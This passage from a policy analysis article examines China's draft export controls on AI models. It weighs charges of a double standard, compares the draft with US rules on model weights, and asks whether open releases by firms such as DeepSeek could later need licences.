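Critics can fairly call this a double standard. In July Xi asked other countries not to stretch the idea of national security, and in October his ministries cited national security themselves. In 2023 China's governance initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and now members of a group that China founded would get Chinese technology more easily than others. The second complaint is weaker because any state can apply to join WAICO, which was never true of the American arrangements that Beijing objected to. The charge mostly fails for open models, because Xi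 encouraged openness without promising it and the draft makes open releases easier than other restricted exports.

The ministry says the changes are routine and target no country. It has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001 and will remove technology that becomes outdated. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to import most of its technology but now exports a good deal, so it needs rules for both directions. Other governments also control technology exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, then briefly restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's models a year later. The American rule was less strict on open models in one respect, because a developer could publish without permission, whereas a Chinese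 developer with a restricted model would need the automatic licence first.

The controls also address a real danger. Hardly any government would want to export software that writes and alters its own malicious code, and AsiaOne reported that China and the United States set up a channel in September to tell each other about AI incidents. The limits of the prohibited category are less clear. The ministry says that most entries have specific technical thresholds, but a general model that is good enough at programming will also be able to write malicious code. If a future Kimi or DeepSeek model fell into the prohibited category, the exemption for open source wouldn't help, because nobody can license a prohibited export.

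The draft therefore matters more for what officials could do later than for what it does now. The ministries can turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one by changing a line in the catalogue, which they have promised to keep adjusting. They have used it this way before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, then needed Beijing's permission to sell the part of the app that buyers most wanted.

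Liang Wenfeng says that DeepSeek will keep publishing its models, perhaps including the most advanced ones, whereas Alex He doubts that Chinese companies will stay open once they catch up. Both could be right about different companies. Webster's point about hacking raises another possibility, that companies will still want to publish but officials will decide the next model is too dangerous to release.

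The October registrations are weak evidence here, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had little to lose by filing and Beijing had good reason to reassure foreign customers. The first flagship model to need a licence under the final catalogue will be stronger evidence, especially if it is good enough at hacking to worry the officials who review the application.
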